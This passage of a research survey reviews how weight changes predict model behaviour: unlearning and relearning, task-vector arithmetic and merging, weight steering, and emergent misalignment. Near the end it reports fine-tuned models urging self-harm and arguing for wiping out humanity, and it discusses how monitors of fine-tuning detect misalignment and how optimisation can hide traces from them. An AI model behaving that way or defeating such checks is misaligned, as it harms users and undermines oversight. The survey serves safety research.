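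Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a closer test of whether connectivity predicts relearning in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*. They made models unlearn the same material using either the full set of texts or a random 5 or 10 per cent of it. The resulting models forgot the material about equally well and were almost perfectly connected by straight lines. But in some tests, later training on unrelated data brought the knowledge back faster and more fully in the models that had unlearned from fewer texts, a difference that connectivity did not reveal.

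### Which weights moved

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that resistance depends on which weights unlearning changes, and propose a score to measure this. (This is Yi Chen, not the Chen of the basin experiments.) Each weight Wᵢⱼ in a layer multiplies a signal arriving on input channel j. Let fⱼ be the typical size of that signal on forgotten data and rⱼ its size on retained data. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the importance of the weight to each kind of data is

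Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| fⱼ / rⱼ and Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ / fⱼ

If D lists the squared change in every weight during unlearning, the forget–retain alignment gap is

score = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

The cosine is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they don't overlap. A high score means unlearning mostly changed weights that matter for the forgotten data rather than those that matter for the remaining data.

Suppose a layer has two weights of size 1. The first channel's signal is 4 on forgotten data and 1 on retained data, and the second channel's signal is 1 on forgotten data and 4 on retained data. Then F is (4, 0.25) and R is (0.25, 4). Changing only the first weight gives a score of about 0.94. Changing both weights by the same amount moves the layer 1.4 times as far but gives a score of zero.

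The argument for the score is that, in a linear layer, the gradient for Wᵢⱼ contains the signal on channel j as a factor. If that signal is zero on retained data, training on those data cannot change the weight, so the change made by unlearning remains. This holds only to first order, because training also changes earlier layers, which may make the channel active. The argument is weaker still if training includes forgotten data, which activate the channel directly.

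Chen and colleagues tested the score in this harder case, on language models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. They measured how much more of the forgotten text each model could reproduce after training on forgotten and retained data together. The table gives each predictor's rank correlation with that increase, which should be close to −1 for a good predictor.

| Checkpoints | Distance | Alignment score |
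|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| Models with 1 billion weights | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| Models with 3 billion weights | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| The 24 left without Chen and colleagues' own unlearning method | −0.10 | −0.74 |

The last row excludes the paper's own method, which sets to zero the weights that the score treats as important for forgotten data and so could have inflated the score's correlation. Without that method, the score's correlation hardly changes, but the correlation for distance nearly disappears.

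A model can move far from its earlier weights without losing much knowledge. Chen and colleagues added random noise to a model with 14 billion weights until it had moved almost as far as their pruned version. Its accuracy on questions about cybersecurity was still 56.2 per cent, against 58.3 for the reference model. After further training on retained data, the noisy model's accuracy fell by 2.7 points, compared with 1.2 for the pruned model. The noisy model therefore looked very resistant when judged by distance or by the lack of any return, even though noise had removed little of the knowledge. The alignment scores, multiplied by 100, were 0.39 for the noisy model and 9.20 for the pruned one.

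The score is much worse at comparing methods that change nearly every weight a little, as most unlearning by gradient descent does. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks these dense updates only coarsely. In their averages for the smaller model, it ranks the four dense methods in reverse order. RMU, which scrambles a model's internal features on forgotten data, has the highest score and the largest return of knowledge. NPO, which trains a model to disfavour the forgotten answers, has the lowest score and the smallest return. The scores differ only in the third decimal place, so the order may mean little.

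A score can reach a high correlation just by separating sparse edits from dense ones. If 12 of the 30 checkpoints came from pruning and all of them resisted better than the rest, a score that separated the two groups but ordered the checkpoints within each group at random would average about −0.72, which would account for most of the −0.78. This explains the result less well when Chen and colleagues' own method is excluded, because separating 6 pruned checkpoints from 18 others would give only about −0.56.

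The score takes 25 seconds to compute for a model with a billion weights, while the shortest relearning run in the study takes about half an hour. But computing the score requires the original weights, the unlearned weights, and samples of both the forgotten and the retained data.

### Measuring how long the return takes

Most of these results concern how much knowledge returns under a fixed amount of training. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure the speed of relearning instead. Their relearning convergence delay is the area under the relearning curve:

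delay = Σₜ [L(wₜ) − L_min]

Here L is the loss on the forgotten data, wₜ are the weights after t steps of relearning, and L_min is the lowest loss that training can reach. The delay is large if the loss starts high or falls slowly.

Measuring the delay requires the relearning run itself, so it is not a forecast. But Tran and Woo derive an upper limit from the geometry at the start. For a convex loss and plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/λmax, each step removes at least a share 1/κ of the excess loss, where κ is the condition number. Adding up what remains after each step gives

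delay ≤ κ [L(w₀) − L_min]

This is only a worst case, and it may not hold for a real network, whose loss isn't convex.

Delay also combines the speed of learning with the starting loss. Suppose two networks halve their excess loss at every step, one starting from 1 and the other from 10. Their delays are 2 and 20, but they take 4 and 7 steps to bring the excess down to 0.1. A method can therefore increase delay tenfold by making the network much worse at the forgotten task, without slowing its learning.

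In Tran and Woo's image classifiers, adding noise to the weights during unlearning generally led to long delays in relearning, and the ranking of methods was much the same at three learning rates. In an image generator that had unlearned how to produce nude images, adding both noise and gradient ascent to two existing methods instead shortened the delay, from 538 to 517 in one case and from 530 to 507 in the other. Tran and Woo attribute this reversal to the Adam optimiser, which was used for relearning. The differences are small, but a theory built on plain gradient descent had predicted a longer delay.

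A rival predictor uses a model's internal activations instead of the shape of the loss. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) translate activations from the middle and later layers into words and check whether a forgotten name is among the ten strongest candidates, even though the model doesn't output it. They score each model on a scale that runs from a control model, which never trained on the forgotten data, to the original model. Of 398 publicly available unlearned models, 85 per cent held more traces of the forgotten data than the control.

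Among the retrained models, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.70 with the number of steps a model took to regain half its original confidence in the forgotten answers, so models with more traces tended to recover sooner. The measure's correlation with the number of facts that returned was only 0.35, and it fell to 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting. The measure was no better than guessing at predicting which individual facts would return.

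Song and colleagues also tried using the measure as a training target. Penalising internal traces during unlearning lowered the measure from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that later returned rose from 28 to 39 per cent. The training had hidden the traces without removing the knowledge. Distance has the same problem, since a developer can increase it without removing any knowledge.

### Distance that leaves the function unchanged

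Weight teleportation moves a network to different weights that give the same outputs, using symmetries such as reordering neurons or rescaling the weights on either side of a unit. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses it to protect privacy. An attacker with the weights from before and after unlearning can learn about the forgotten data from the difference, so *WARP* adds weight changes that hide this information. It also chooses changes that shrink the gradients on the forgotten data. In the main version, the changes are restricted to directions that hardly affect the network on retained data, and are not exact symmetries.

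Across six unlearning methods, teleportation reduced the attackers' advantage by up to 64 per cent when they saw only the network's outputs, and by up to 92 per cent when they also saw its weights. Maheri and colleagues tested attempts to identify or reconstruct the forgotten data. They did not test relearning, and a network that reveals less about its old data may still relearn them just as quickly.

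Exact symmetries are a serious objection to using distance to predict relearning. In the earlier network with two hidden units and weights (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5), swapping the units gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1). This moves the weights by a distance of 1, but each unit still receives the same gradients as before. Training from the new weights is the same run with the units in a different order, so relearning takes exactly as many steps. In a large network, shuffling the neurons can move the weights very far without affecting relearning.

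Rescaling can be even more misleading, because it also changes the speed of learning, as the one-unit network in the discussion of flatness showed.

These examples don't refute Siddiqui and colleagues' finding, because none of their unlearning methods deliberately moves weights along symmetries. For methods like these, distance can still indicate how much of the old solution is gone. Distance stops being informative when someone optimises for it or compares networks whose neurons are in different orders. Aligning the networks before measuring would remove some of the spurious distance, but it has the same drawbacks here as it does for barriers.

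### Knowledge that was never there

A network often needs much less training to recover unlearned knowledge than to learn something it never knew. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried several ways to keep knowledge of biology out of them. They then trained the models on biology and counted the tokens each needed to match an ordinary model's loss on the subject.

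| How the model came to lack biology | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Learned it, then unlearned it with RMU | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 85 million |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science articles | 92 million |

The unlearned model needed about a seventh as much training as the models that had never seen the articles. Also leaving the neighbouring subjects out of those models' training data made only a small difference. The unlearned model learned faster because of what it had kept from its earlier training, which distance from earlier weights is meant to measure.

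*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar lag in a protein-sequence model pretrained without viral proteins, compared with an unfiltered one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the filtered model began 0.116 behind on viral proteins and was still 0.063 behind after 3,000 steps of fine-tuning. The evidence that the gap lasted is mixed, since one analysis gives a range of 0.033 to 0.097 and another finds no significant difference. A filtered model that later trained on the withheld data showed no gap.

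Unlearned models do not always have this head start. *UNO* (2025) reports a test in which image generators trained briefly on a few examples of a class they had unlearned. The unlearned models regained more of the class than a model retrained without it when the images were photographs of faces, but less when they were handwritten digits. Unlearning can therefore leave a network less able to learn something than if it had never encountered it. How well a model seems to have forgotten a class does not show whether it will regain more or less of it than a retrained model would.

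Predictors that work for unlearned knowledge mostly can't be applied to new behaviours, because they depend on the weights from before the unlearning. If the network never had a behaviour, there is no such checkpoint to measure from. We could measure the distance to another network that has the behaviour, but much of that distance might only reflect a different ordering of the neurons.

The gradient argument behind the alignment score partly applies here too. If examples of a new behaviour leave an input channel inactive, training on them can't at first change the weights attached to it, whether or not the network once had the behaviour. But this rules out only some weight changes, and the network may be able to learn the behaviour through others. Checking which channels are active also requires examples of the behaviour.

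## Task vectors and model merging

A task vector is the change in weights that fine-tuning on a task produces, τ = θ_tuned − θ₀, where θ₀ is the starting weights. It shows how far training moved the weights and in what direction. Unlike the random changes in Gan and Isola's thickets, a task vector comes from training on the behaviour itself, so computing one requires data that show the behaviour.

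Experiments with task vectors provide evidence about three separate claims: that a network can reach a behaviour by a short, straight move through weight space, that adding several such moves combines their behaviours, and that known moves can be used to predict a behaviour before anyone has trained it.

### Adding, subtracting and forming analogies

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) showed that simple arithmetic on task vectors can change what a model does. The new weights are θ₀ + λτ, where τ is one task vector or a combination of several, and λ is a scale tuned on held-out data.

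Suppose a language model has three weights, all equal to 2. Training it to predict Amazon reviews changes them to (3, 2, 2), and training it to predict Yelp reviews changes them to (2, 3, 2). The task vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Training it to judge whether Amazon reviews are positive changes the weights to (3, 2, 3), which gives a task vector of (1, 0, 1). With λ = 1, we can now make new models without further training:

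- Adding the first two vectors gives weights of (3, 3, 2), for a model that should predict both kinds of review.
- Subtracting the first vector gives (1, 2, 2), for a model that should be worse at Amazon reviews.
- An analogy gives a model that should judge Yelp reviews, although we have no Yelp reviews labelled as positive or negative. We take the vector for judging Amazon reviews, subtract the one for Amazon text and add the one for Yelp text. The result is (0, 1, 1), so the weights become (2, 3, 3).

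To test subtraction, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on eight image tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, and subtracted each task's vector from the original model. They did the same with the language model GPT-2 Large, which they fine-tuned on toxic comments. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the eight tasks and on ImageNet, where they wanted accuracy to stay the same, and the percentage of GPT-2's outputs that a classifier judged toxic. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

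| Change to the weights | Eight tasks | ImageNet | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 75.5 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9 | 72.9 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on the task | 3.9 | 16.3 | 0.0 | over 10¹⁰ |
| Subtracting the task vector | 19.0 | 72.9 | 0.8 | 16.9 |

The random vectors matched the task vectors in size layer by layer, so the direction of the weight change matters far more than its size. Gradient ascent removed the behaviour by severely damaging the model. Subtracting the task vector did much less damage, but it may only suppress a behaviour. In Kodama and colleagues' small networks, a clause that subtraction had removed came back after about 10 passes through data that showed it.

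Adding task vectors also worked well. Models that combined the vectors for two image tasks kept 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models, and the best model that combined all eight kept 91.2 per cent. The eight-task figure depends on model size, and in a later test on the same tasks, a smaller version of CLIP kept only 76.5 per cent.

Adding a single task vector with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. A straight line in weight space therefore leads from the pretrained model to one with any behaviour that fine-tuning can teach, and the open questions are how short that line is and whether going part of the way is enough. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vector settles into its final direction early in fine-tuning. When they added vectors from two image tasks, the merged model's accuracy stopped improving after the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning. They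 worked only with models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and the vectors combined less well when learning rates were high.

### Why the arithmetic can work

If the weight changes are small, we can approximate the network's output for an input x by a first-order expansion around the pretrained weights:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

In this approximation, adding two task vectors changes the output by the sum of the changes each would make alone. One task can still interfere with another, even in an exactly linear model. In the earlier unlearning example, training only on the retained input also changed the output for the forgotten input.

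Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, identify the missing condition as weight disentanglement, which means that each vector changes the function only on its own task's inputs. For tasks whose inputs don't overlap, the condition is

f(x; θ₀ + Σₜ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₛτₛ) if x belongs to task s, and f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to no task

A model can be disentangled without being linear in its weights. For example, a model that outputs w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ is disentangled for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), because each weight affects the output for only one of them.

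*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* tested whether linearity explains task arithmetic by replacing CLIP with its first-order expansion and adding the same eight task vectors to it. In the smallest model, the vectors raised average accuracy from 48.4 per cent to 57.1 per cent in the linear version and 71.4 per cent in the real network. Linearity therefore accounts for some of the gain but not all of it. Fine-tuning the linear version from the start raised accuracy to 76.5 per cent and produced vectors that interfered less with one another.

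Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned networks from random weights, each network partly learned its task, and accuracy averaged 48.5 per cent. Adding their task vectors together gave an accuracy of 5.5 per cent, about the same as the untrained network. Even in pretrained models, interference grew once the researchers scaled the vectors beyond their original length.

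The condition suits tasks that use different images, such as recognising digits and recognising cars. It is harder to apply to a trait such as flattery, which can affect a chat model's answer to almost any prompt. Two such traits will usually act on the same inputs, so we can require at most that their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

Another way to understand addition is to compare it with training on all the tasks together. According to *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025), a task vector from one step of gradient descent on a task's whole dataset is exactly −η∇L(θ₀). Adding such vectors for several tasks is therefore the same as taking one step on the sum of their losses. With more steps, the two procedures differ by a term that depends on the tasks' Hessians and grows with η².

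Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and two tasks each have the loss ½(w − 1)². With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on either task moves the weight to 0.1. The two task vectors sum to 0.2, which is also where one step of joint training on the summed loss leads. If we train on each task until it converges, each vector is 1 and their sum is 2, but joint training ends at 1. Scaling the sum by λ = ½ corrects the overshoot, and in practice λ is usually below 1.

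Across seven image tasks, merging models after one pass through the data worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. The exact result doesn't apply to an ordinary pass, which contains many small steps, but the gradients from the first five passes all pointed in similar directions. So an early task vector may contain little more than the gradient of the target loss at the starting weights.

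### How two vectors interfere

The next term of the expansion shows how the effects of two vectors can fail to add up:

f(θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) − f(θ₀ + τ_A) − f(θ₀ + τ_B) + f(θ₀) ≈ τ_Aᵀ H_f τ_B

H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of the output (not of the loss). Take a network that outputs ab, with a = b = 1, and let τ_A = (1, 0) and τ_B = (0, 1). Either vector alone raises the output from 1 to 2, so adding their effects gives 3. But the merged weights are (2, 2), and the output is 4. The cross term on the right equals 1, which accounts for the difference.

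These two vectors are perpendicular and still interact, so being perpendicular isn't enough to prevent interference. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks were close to perpendicular and speculated that this lets them combine with little interference, but it can't be the whole reason. It is also weak evidence that two tasks won't interfere, since two random directions among a billion weights are almost always close to perpendicular.

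A merge can fail even if the outputs are linear in the weights and so have no cross term. As in the earlier canyon example, B's vector does far more harm to A's performance if it moves the weights in directions where A's loss is steep.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) tests which of these effects causes merged language models to collapse. Zhu ran each prompt through the original model, the model with each of two task vectors added separately, and the merged model. At every layer, Zhu computed the exact cross term of the internal signals, the same four-way difference as above. Removing this term from working merges reduced the non-additive part of the output by about 19 per cent. In collapsed merges, removing all of it repaired nothing, so the damage came from the vectors' separate effects. This held at both model sizes tested and for both ways of producing the collapse.

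Zhu fixed 81 predictions before collecting the data, including the criteria for a successful repair, which makes the negative result more convincing. The negative result also fits the canyon example better than the ab example. Measures of how far the merged model's internal signals shifted ranked merging methods correctly where the cross term did not, though computing them requires running the merged model.

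The amount of interaction also depends on the prompt, so a single number can't fully describe the interference between two vectors. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) fine-tuned language models on six tasks and measured 12 pairs of the resulting task vectors. On mathematics prompts, each pair's combined effect was close to the sum of the two separate effects. On code prompts, the vectors interacted strongly and in ways particular to each pair, so a ranking based on some pairs didn't carry over to others.

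Developers can also try to prevent interference during fine-tuning. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) penalises changes that would disturb the model on other tasks. It uses an approximate curvature matrix from those tasks in place of their data, but someone with access to the data must first compute the matrix.

### Predicting whether a merge will work

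Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tried to predict collapse from the weights alone. For every weight, they calculate the variance of the change across the K fine-tuned models. If Ī is the average variance, their score is

c √(Ī/K)

where c is the number by which they multiply the average task vector, normally 1/K. If one model moved a weight by +3 and another by −1, the variance is 4 and the score is 0.71. If both moved it by +3, the score is zero.

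Lee and colleagues tested 22 merges from four families of language models. Seven performed far worse than the original model, and the other 15 stayed within about a point of it or improved. The score was above their threshold for five of the seven failures and for none of the harmless merges. They predicted 14 of the outcomes in advance and got 12 right, while predicting "harmless" every time would have got nine right. The score therefore added information, but it identified only three of the five failures among those 14 merges.

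Much of the score's success may also come from one group of models. Four of the five merges above the threshold included a Qwen2.5 model trained heavily on code, and all 28 public pairs screened without a code model scored below half the threshold. The size of the weight changes alone separated the failures from the harmless merges about as well as the score did. Merges with more disagreement in sign, which several merging methods try to remove, tended to be the harmless ones.

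One of the two failed merges that the score missed combined Qwen2.5's coding model with its instruction-following version. Their weights had moved in nearly the same direction, so the variance was low, yet average accuracy on six tests fell from 68.1 per cent in the original model to 39.3 per cent after merging. In the layers that Lee and colleagues merged, the merged model was roughly halfway between the original model and the coding models. Moving a model partway towards a behaviour can therefore damage abilities that the models at both ends have.

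Their repair method works mainly by undoing the merge. On the pair of mathematics and coding models they studied most closely, it shrank the average task vector to 2.2 per cent of its length, which brought the average score on six tests back to 67.8 per cent. Shrinking every change equally to the same total length gave 68.1 per cent. The repaired model was slightly better than the original at coding, but it scored only 30.2 per cent on harder mathematics problems, compared with 53.6 per cent for the mathematics model.

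Predicting how well a merge will work is harder than spotting a collapse. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of CLIP on each of 20 image tasks. For each version, they merged all 190 pairs of the resulting models by five methods. They combined 28 measurements into a linear predictor and tested it on pairs that included a task it had not seen. The correlation between its predictions and the merged models' accuracy relative to the separate models ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the merging method and the version of CLIP.

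The most useful measurements compared the gradients of the two models' losses, using ten examples from each task. Removing them lowered the average correlation from 0.54 to 0.40 in one version of CLIP and from 0.65 to 0.52 in the other. Removing the measurements of the task vectors' lengths and angles lowered it by only about 0.01. So the weights alone can reveal a gross collapse, but ranking ordinary merges depends much more on having a little data from each task. As Zhu summarises it, *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) similarly found that incompatible internal representations predict collapse, while conflicting weight changes do not.

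The original model's existing knowledge may also affect whether a newly learned fact survives merging. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of a language model with three billion weights on each of 824 factual questions it had got wrong, and kept the 639 copies that learned the answer. They then merged the weight updates from random sets of these copies and recorded how often each fact survived. Facts survived more often if the original model had come close to giving the right answer. Survival correlated only weakly with the size of an update (0.10) and with its largest singular value (0.09), which measures the strength of its dominant direction.

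A simple example shows why nearly known facts would survive merging. Suppose fine-tuning raises the right answer's probability by 0.5 relative to its rival, and merging keeps 30 per cent of that effect, or 0.15. The merged model will still prefer the right answer if it began 0.1 behind, but not if it began 0.3 behind. In a second test, on 81 broader tasks, those that the original model did well on also survived better. This result is less informative, because a merged model that falls back to its original behaviour will still do well on those tasks.

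Rahamim and colleagues conclude that whether an update survives merging depends mostly on the update itself, since the most robust facts survived regardless of what they were merged with. Zhou and colleagues found that success depends on what the update is merged with and on the merging method. The two settings are very different, so both conclusions could be right where they were tested. An update that corrects one fact has fewer ways to conflict with other updates than one that teaches a whole image task.

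### A direction from two opposite behaviours

A task vector contains everything that changed in fine-tuning, including the style and length of the training answers. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, isolate one trait by fine-tuning the same model twice. They first have the model answer simple questions under an instruction to show the trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and then under an instruction to show its opposite. They remove the instructions, fine-tune one copy on each set of answers, and subtract:

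w = θ₊ − θ₋

Adding a multiple of w, the difference between the two task vectors, to a model should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken it. Fierro and Roger call this contrastive weight steering. If the two task vectors are (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first weight controls the style of the answers and the second controls sycophancy, then w is (0, 2) because the shared change in style cancels out. The method needs examples of both behaviours, but only from a narrow set of questions.

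The main comparison was with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. On questions unlike those used to build the direction, weight steering controlled sycophancy better, and it changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. It also reduced sycophancy that came from later training. In one test, the model was trained on mathematics problems in which the user's suggested answer was always right, then tested on problems in which it was always wrong. Subtracting the direction made the model less likely to agree with the user and preserved much of what it had learned about the task.

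They also tested "evil" and refusal. A weight direction for "evil" carried over to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions better than activation steering did. When the model reasoned before answering, activation steering more often produced a final answer that conflicted with the reasoning. For refusal, they fine-tuned a model on school mathematics and then gave it harmful requests worded like mathematics problems. A weight direction built from openly harmful requests restored refusals, but activation steering from the same data did not. Mixing refusal examples into the mathematics training also worked surprisingly well.

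Fierro and Roger point out that the tasks in these comparisons were simple, that they tested only one kind of activation steering thoroughly, and that they checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. The weak results for activation steering may also reflect where and how they applied it. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* derives conditions under which, to first order, changing the weights and changing the activations have the same effect. Its steering method came within 0.4 to 1.5 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04 per cent as many parameters.

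These experiments show that a modest move in a straight line through weight space can strengthen or weaken a trait on questions well beyond those used to find the direction. They don't show that the trait was only a few training steps away, because finding the direction already took two fine-tuning runs.

### Comparing a training run with a known direction

The same direction can help a developer check what other training has done to a model. If fine-tuning on some new data changes the weights by τ, its cosine similarity with the trait direction w is

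cos(τ, w) = τᵀw / (‖τ‖ ‖w‖)

Fierro and Roger tried this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. They compared updates from datasets known to cause emergent misalignment with updates from control datasets. They built the "evil" direction from either personality questions or other datasets that cause emergent misalignment. With a few exceptions, the updates from the harmful datasets were more similar to this direction than the control updates were. The check doesn't require a prompt on which the fine-tuned model misbehaves, so it could be valuable if the bad behaviour is rare.

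The control datasets are essential because they show how similar harmless updates usually are, which a developer needs to know before treating a high cosine as a warning. Two harmless fine-tuning runs from the same model can resemble each other because, for example, both teach the model to give short answers. Random directions are a poor baseline because, with ten million trained values, two of them typically have a cosine of about 0.0003, and almost any similarity looks large by comparison.

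Cosine similarity also doesn't measure how much of a trait the model has gained. With w = (0, 2), an update of (3, 0.5) has a cosine of 0.16. An update of (30, 0.5) moves the sycophancy weight by the same amount, but its cosine is only 0.02 because the other weight moves ten times as far. An update of (0.3, 0.05) has the same cosine as the first, but moves the sycophancy weight only a tenth as far. The length of the update along w, which is τᵀw/‖w‖, would distinguish these cases better, but it would also need comparison with harmless runs.

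Fierro and Roger call the evidence preliminary. They doubt that a developer could do much with a single number that may be unreliable. They also warn that the direction might capture only the kinds of misalignment that people can already recognise. The method would also miss bad behaviour that comes from a model's reasoning at runtime rather than from a trait that training has strengthened, they add.

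Monitoring internal activations has had a larger test. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked seven alignment-related directions in the activations of four language models with seven to nine billion weights. Across 468 checkpoints, the monitors missed 1.8 per cent of dangerous cases and raised false alarms on 2.0 per cent of the others. On another dataset, harmless fine-tuning also caused a large overall shift in activations, and only the pattern across the seven directions distinguished it from dangerous fine-tuning. This is a good reason not to rely on the size of a weight change either.

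Cosine similarity seems much less useful without a reference behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) measured how sharply the path of the weights turned during training by comparing the changes five steps before and after each point. The measure spiked at step 200 in one run, but the spike didn't correspond to any change in emergent misalignment. Identifying what training had turned towards would require a comparison with a known behaviour.

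All these monitors examine updates that have already happened, so they can detect a behaviour but not forecast it. Before training, a developer could instead compare w with the negative gradient on the new data, which is the direction of the first step. If the first-order approximation holds, this comparison would predict whether the trait will initially grow. It would take little compute once the trait's direction is known, but a gradient from a few examples can be noisy, and later steps may go in a different direction.

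### Behaviours that have no vector yet

Analogies come closest to predicting the vector for an untrained behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues tested the review analogy on T5, a family of language models. Without using labelled Yelp reviews, the analogy raised the smallest model's accuracy on Yelp from 88.6 per cent, the result of training only on labelled Amazon reviews, to 89.9 per cent. Training on labelled Yelp reviews gave 91.1 per cent, so the analogy closed about half the gap. In the largest model, the analogy raised accuracy only from 95.0 to 95.1 per cent, compared with 95.5 per cent after training on labelled Yelp reviews.

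Ilharco and colleagues measured training distance more directly, in labelled examples, using photographs and sketches. To improve recognition of sketches of one group of objects, they added the vectors for sketches of a second group and photographs of the first, then subtracted the vector for photographs of the second. Accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points on average, about as much as training on a hundred labelled sketches of the first group would have achieved. When they did have some of these sketches, fine-tuning from the edited weights consistently gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning from the original ones.

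Theory supports this only under certain conditions. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that, for a simplified transformer on binary classification tasks, combining vectors from unrelated tasks can produce a model that handles a wide range of new tasks. The guarantee depends on choosing the right coefficients, which requires some information about the new task. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) uses Taylor expansions to bound the error when existing vectors replace an unseen one. Its bounds for addition are tightest when fine-tuning has little to change, so they are again most useful for behaviours that a model almost has.

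A collection of known task vectors covers very little of weight space. If the vector for a new behaviour pointed in a random direction, eight known vectors in a network with a billion weights would capture on average eight billionths of its squared length. Task analogies work because related tasks share structure, and someone has to know which tasks are related before doing the arithmetic. A behaviour that resembles nothing in the collection could have a vector almost perpendicular to every known one and still take only a few training steps to learn.

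## Why narrow fine-tuning can produce broad misalignment

Fine-tuning data contain examples of a behaviour on only some prompts, and more than one set of weights usually fits those examples. A model trained on bad medical advice might learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it might become harmful on every subject. Either model would do well on the training data, so we can't predict from a low target loss alone which outcome training will produce.

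In the original case of emergent misalignment, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). A copy trained on secure code did not behave this way.

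How often broad misalignment appeared depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20 per cent on eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Even so, experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026).

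### Two solutions to one task

A model with two weights, g and m, shows how training could favour the broader behaviour. Suppose its tendency to give harmful answers is 3g + m on medical questions and 3g on all others, so g affects all answers and m affects only medical ones. Both weights start at zero. Training on bad medical advice minimises the loss ½(3g + m − 1)², which pushes the medical tendency towards 1.

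The weights (g, m) = (0, 1) fit the data without changing the model's behaviour on other subjects, while (1/3, 0) fit the data equally well but make the model harmful on every subject. Gradient descent from zero moves three times as fast along g as along m and ends at (0.3, 0.1). The harmful tendency on other subjects is then 0.9, although no training example concerned them.

The outcome depends on how strongly each weight affects the training answers. If the tendency were g + 3m on medical questions and g elsewhere, training would end at (0.1, 0.3), and the tendency on other subjects would be only 0.1. Emergent misalignment would make sense if real models resembled the first case, so that a small change along some direction in weight space made answers harmful on any subject.

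### Forcing a model to stay narrow

Soligo and colleagues looked for such a direction in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. After they fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, about 60 per cent of its answers to medical questions were bad advice, and about 40 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

Training the model to give bad advice only about medicine was difficult. The first attempt mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. Broad misalignment disappeared at a ratio of 1 to 12, but by then the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

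A penalty on changes in other domains worked better. GPT-4o rewrote each medical example as a closely parallel one on another subject, such as finance, and the training loss became

L = L_medical + βD

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the original and fine-tuned models' predicted probabilities differ on the parallel examples, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions.

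A model trained with a weaker penalty could look narrow at first, giving no misaligned answers, but become broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up its weight changes. Training had evidently moved the weights in the direction that produces broad misalignment, but not far enough for the behaviour to show. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the weight changes no longer had this effect, and they used those models for their comparisons.

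They also found that training repeatedly on about four distinct examples could produce narrow misalignment in the smallest adapter they tried, and 15 to 25 examples could do so in a larger one. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

### Efficiency and stability

To compare narrow and general solutions, Soligo and colleagues trained both kinds in three forms: a steering vector for the model's activations, a rank-1 LoRA adapter and a rank-32 LoRA adapter. An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions its added matrix can use. All of the solutions acted on layer 24 of the model's 48.

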